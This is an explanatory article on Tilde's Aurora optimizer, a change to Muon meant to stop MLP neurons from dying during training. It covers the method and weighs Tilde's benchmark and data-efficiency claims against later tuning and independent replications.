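Tilde has mostly applied interpretability to training by tracking individual neurons as a model trains, finding a fault and changing the optimizer to remove it. The main example is Aurora, which Tilde introduced on its blog on 5 May 2026. Aurora modifies Muon, a popular optimizer that had left more than a quarter of the neurons in one layer of a test model doing almost nothing. Aurora prevents this. Tilde's models also performed better when trained with Aurora than with Muon, though later tests found a smaller gain than the post suggested.

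Tilde's job adverts mention both applied interpretability, which fits the steering in *Sieve*, and "pretraining science", the study of how models learn from large amounts of text before any fine-tuning. By June 2026, Dewulf and colleagues were recommending "bottom-up optimizer design", where researchers start from what they observe in real training runs rather than from a theoretical model. This is interpretability only in a broad sense, because Aurora uses no SAEs or steering and didn't require anyone to work out what any neuron represents.

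### Sparse attention and mixtures of experts

Two other releases deal with the amount of computation models need. Attention lets each token in a transformer use information from earlier tokens. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so a text of 64,000 tokens needs about 2 billion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the number. The post "Sparsity is Cool" comes with Tilde's code for a DeepSeek design that needs less computation. In this design, the model uses summaries of earlier blocks of text, the full contents of the few blocks that look most relevant, and the most recent tokens.

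MoMoE is software for mixture-of-experts models. These models replace a layer's single large block of neurons with many smaller blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This saves computation, but the chip has to sort tokens between experts and run many small multiplications, which is hard to do efficiently.

Other groups have worked on the same problem. *SonicMoE* reports 45% less activation memory and 1.86 times the throughput of another library, ScatterMoE, for a model with 7 billion parameters. The gain in full training was smaller, at about 1.4 times the throughput per chip. With SonicMoE, 64 chips processed 213 billion tokens a day, while 96 chips processed 225 billion with ScatterMoE. None of these figures compares SonicMoE with MoMoE.

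### What Muon does to a gradient

Aurora concerns the ordinary block of neurons in a transformer layer, called the MLP. The MLP multiplies a token's activation, a list of n numbers, by a matrix to get m neuron values, and m is often about four times n. A second matrix later turns these values back into n numbers. The first matrix is tall, with m rows and n columns, and each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. (Many models have two such tall matrices side by side, but the argument is the same.)

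At each training step, the program computes a gradient. This is a matrix of the same shape that gives, for every weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Muon transforms the gradient first, after averaging it over recent steps. Any gradient matrix M factors as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon discards the strengths and uses

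update = U Vᵀ

so a few strong directions can't dominate the update. If M is tall and none of its strengths is zero, the columns of the result are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are all at right angles to one another. This step is called orthogonalization.

Here is an invented case with four neurons and two inputs:

| Neuron | Row of the gradient | Row of Muon's update |
|---|---|---|
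| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.02, 0) | (0.01, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) |

The first column was twice as strong as the second, and Muon has given both a length of 1. But the rows are still uneven, as neuron 3 had 1% of neuron 1's gradient and still gets 1% of neuron 1's update.

A neuron's leverage score is the squared length of its row in U, which for a tall matrix is also the squared length of its row in Muon's update. The scores in the table are about 1, 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001. They always add up to n, so the average is n/m, or 0.5 here, and a neuron with a high score leaves less for the others. Dewulf and colleagues also prove a limit on the score of neuron i:

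ℓᵢ ≤ (‖Mᵢ‖ / σ)²

‖Mᵢ‖ is the length of the neuron's row in the gradient and σ is the smallest strength in Σ. A neuron whose gradient is small compared with σ must therefore get a small update.

### How neurons die

Muon's constraint allows updates that ignore some neurons completely. Both of these matrices have orthonormal columns:

| Neuron | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
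| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |

With A as the update, neurons 3 and 4 learn nothing from this step. With B, all four rows have the same length, about 0.71. Muon does nothing to make the update more like B than A. Row lengths can't differ in a square matrix, because orthonormal columns force every row to have length 1. In a wide matrix, Muon makes the rows orthonormal, so their lengths are also equal.

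One small update would do little harm, but it can lead to more small updates. When a neuron has small outgoing weights, the gradient for its incoming weights is small, and when it is barely active, the gradient for its outgoing weights is small too. If both are true, Muon makes small updates to the incoming weights, the neuron stays barely active, and the next gradients are small again. AdamW, another common optimizer, is less prone to this loop because it scales each weight's update using that weight's own recent gradients.

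Tilde reported in its post that over a quarter of the neurons in the layer it measured were effectively dead by step 500. If that run used the paper's settings of 4 million tokens per step and 100 billion tokens in total, step 500 was 2% of the way through training. In the paper, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and did not recover.

Dewulf and colleagues also looked for dead neurons in two published models that other developers trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average and its activation was below 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, Essential AI's 8.3-billion-parameter model, they found about 5,630 dead neurons, only about 1% of the model's 524,288. Most were in the first ten layers. Nearly all were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they probably weren't neurons that activate only on certain subjects.

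The second model, Laguna-XS.2, is a mixture of experts with one ordinary MLP, in its first layer. About 28% of the neurons in that MLP were dead. The researchers found no such problem in the experts, whose matrices are wide. Aurora therefore has less to fix in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest recent models. Dewulf and colleagues call the survey preliminary because a neuron that has finished learning a stable feature can look much like a dead one to anyone who didn't see the training.

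### How Aurora changes the update

An earlier optimizer, NorMuon, rescales the rows of Muon's update using a running average of their past sizes. This gives larger updates to neurons that had been getting small ones, but the columns are no longer orthonormal.

In practice, Muon approximates the orthogonalization because the exact calculation is slow. In Tilde's experiments on a model with 340 million parameters, replacing a common fast approximation with the exact calculation lowered the loss from 2.607 to 2.577. Rescaling rows also helped, especially when the team did it only in the tall matrices and without NorMuon's running average. Tilde called that version U-NorMuon.

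Aurora tries to get equal rows and orthonormal columns together. It repeats two steps:

1. Rescale every row to length √(n/m).
2. Orthogonalize the result, as Muon does.

In the invented gradient above, the first step gives all four neurons a row of length 0.71. The columns are already orthonormal, so the second step changes nothing, which is unusual. If the four rows instead point at 0, 90, 30 and 90 degrees, orthogonalization makes their lengths unequal again. After one round the lengths are 0.77, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.68. After a second they are 0.73, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.69, which is closer to 0.71. The real algorithm also damps the rescaling, which Dewulf and colleagues found made it converge better. They prove that undamped alternation converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the solution meets a technical condition.

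Each round needs its own orthogonalization, so two rounds take about twice as much computation as Muon's single round. On a single chip, this slowed the training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model by about 24%. On eight chips, the slowdown was under 1%, because the chips could do the extra work while exchanging gradients.

### Tilde's results

Tilde compared the optimizers on models with 1.1 billion parameters, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.26 with Aurora, 2.31 with Muon and 2.33 with NorMuon. The 0.05 difference between Aurora and Muon means the model trained with Aurora gives the correct next token about 5% more probability, on a geometric average. Tilde also tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and on MMLU. Both have four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

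Seven weeks later, the paper gave new scores for the same comparison, after the team had found better settings for the optimizers:

| Optimizer | HellaSwag, May post | HellaSwag, June paper | MMLU, May post | MMLU, June paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 65.1 | 67.2 | 27.1 | 29.7 |
| NorMuon | 64.6 | 68.6 | 25.8 | 30.1 |
| Aurora | 67.6 | 68.4 | 37.9 | 38.8 |

The baselines gained more from the tuning than Aurora did. Aurora's lead over Muon on HellaSwag fell from 2.5 points to 1.2, and NorMuon overtook Aurora. Part of the original lead evidently came from poorly tuned baselines.

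MMLU is the exception, as Aurora's 9-point lead there remained after the tuning. MMLU also accounts for nearly all of Aurora's advantage in the paper. Across all eight benchmarks, Aurora averages 57.2 and Muon 56.0, but without MMLU the averages are 59.8 and 59.7.

One large gain alongside seven small or negative changes is hard to interpret. Small models often stay near 25% on MMLU until they learn to match the right answer to its letter, and then improve quickly. The model trained with Aurora may have reached that point sooner without learning much more about the subjects. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, and at 340 million parameters Aurora's MMLU score of 24.0 was the lowest of the four optimizers.

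The benchmarks also raise doubt about how much dead neurons matter. U-NorMuon eliminated them in all of Tilde's settings, yet at 1.1 billion parameters it averaged 55.5, slightly below Muon. Dewulf and colleagues would attribute Aurora's better score to its orthonormal columns, and they may be right. But they also found that Aurora's advantage in loss grew as they made the MLP wider, which fits the dead-neuron explanation because a wider MLP divides the same total leverage among more neurons.

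### The claim of 100x data efficiency

Tilde also claimed "100x data efficiency" in the post. This presumably compares its 100 billion training tokens with the roughly 9 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size. Tilde's Aurora model scored 67.6 on HellaSwag and Llama scores 65.7, so Tilde matched Llama on that benchmark with about a ninetieth of the data.

But the Muon model had the same training data and scored 65.1, which is close to Llama's score. With the June settings, it scored 67.2, beating Llama without using Aurora. Most of the saving on this benchmark must therefore come from something else in Tilde's recipe. The training text is a likely source, since Tilde used the high-quality part of a filtered web collection. The June paper doesn't repeat the claim.

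A fairer measure is how much extra data Muon would need to match Aurora's loss. In an independent study, *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, Zhang and Lin (2026) trained 1.38-billion-parameter models with several optimizers at Columbia University. After 7.66 billion tokens, the test loss was 2.3587 with Muon and 2.3435 with Aurora, a difference of 0.015. Nearly doubling the data to 14.6 billion tokens lowered Muon's loss by 0.067, to 2.2914. By interpolation, Aurora's advantage is worth roughly 15% more data.

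### Independent tests

Zhang and Lin confirm that Aurora improves on Muon, but they found little difference between Aurora and NorMuon. NorMuon's loss of 2.3442 was within 0.0007 of Aurora's, a gap about as large as the variation between their repeated Muon runs. NorMuon also reached 2.3436 with a smaller step size, while they tried Aurora at only one step size for this model. Tilde's post had reported a loss for NorMuon that was 0.07 higher than Aurora's and higher even than Muon's, which again suggests a badly tuned baseline.

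Other results in the study support Tilde's account of where the problem lies. When Zhang and Lin applied NorMuon only to the attention matrices, they got almost the same loss as with Muon. Applying it only to the matrices that lead into the MLP's neurons, or only to those that lead out, gave most of the benefit. This makes sense if the two sets of MLP weights hold each other back, since enlarging the updates to either would break the loop.

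But equal rows are not always better. Zhang and Lin proved that in the worst case NorMuon needs more steps than Muon by a factor that grows with the number of rows. Some neurons may need larger changes than others, and equalizing the rows then turns the update away from the direction that lowers the loss fastest. On an artificial problem with 512 rows, Muon cut the loss by a factor of about 500,000 and NorMuon by about 13,000. The proof doesn't cover Aurora, but it means that a theory of balanced updates can't by itself explain why either optimizer works on language models. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), another optimizer paper, also cites the Aurora post.

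Tilde also competed in the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. In its optimizer track, entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer and its settings. Tilde's entry combined Aurora with another group's method, Contra-Muon, and some further adjustments. It reached the target in 3,175 steps, a record at the time. Aurora alone needed 25 fewer steps than NorMuon, a reduction of less than 1%. Aurora's extra computation didn't count against it because the track measures steps, not time.

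Tilde's record no longer stands. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs in which AI agents worked on the task without human help. The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, beat Tilde's result within 24 hours and reached 2,726 steps in under nine days. The current record may be lower still, because Prime Intellect also scores each agent by the percentage of a gap it closed, and those percentages imply a reference result of 2,600 steps.
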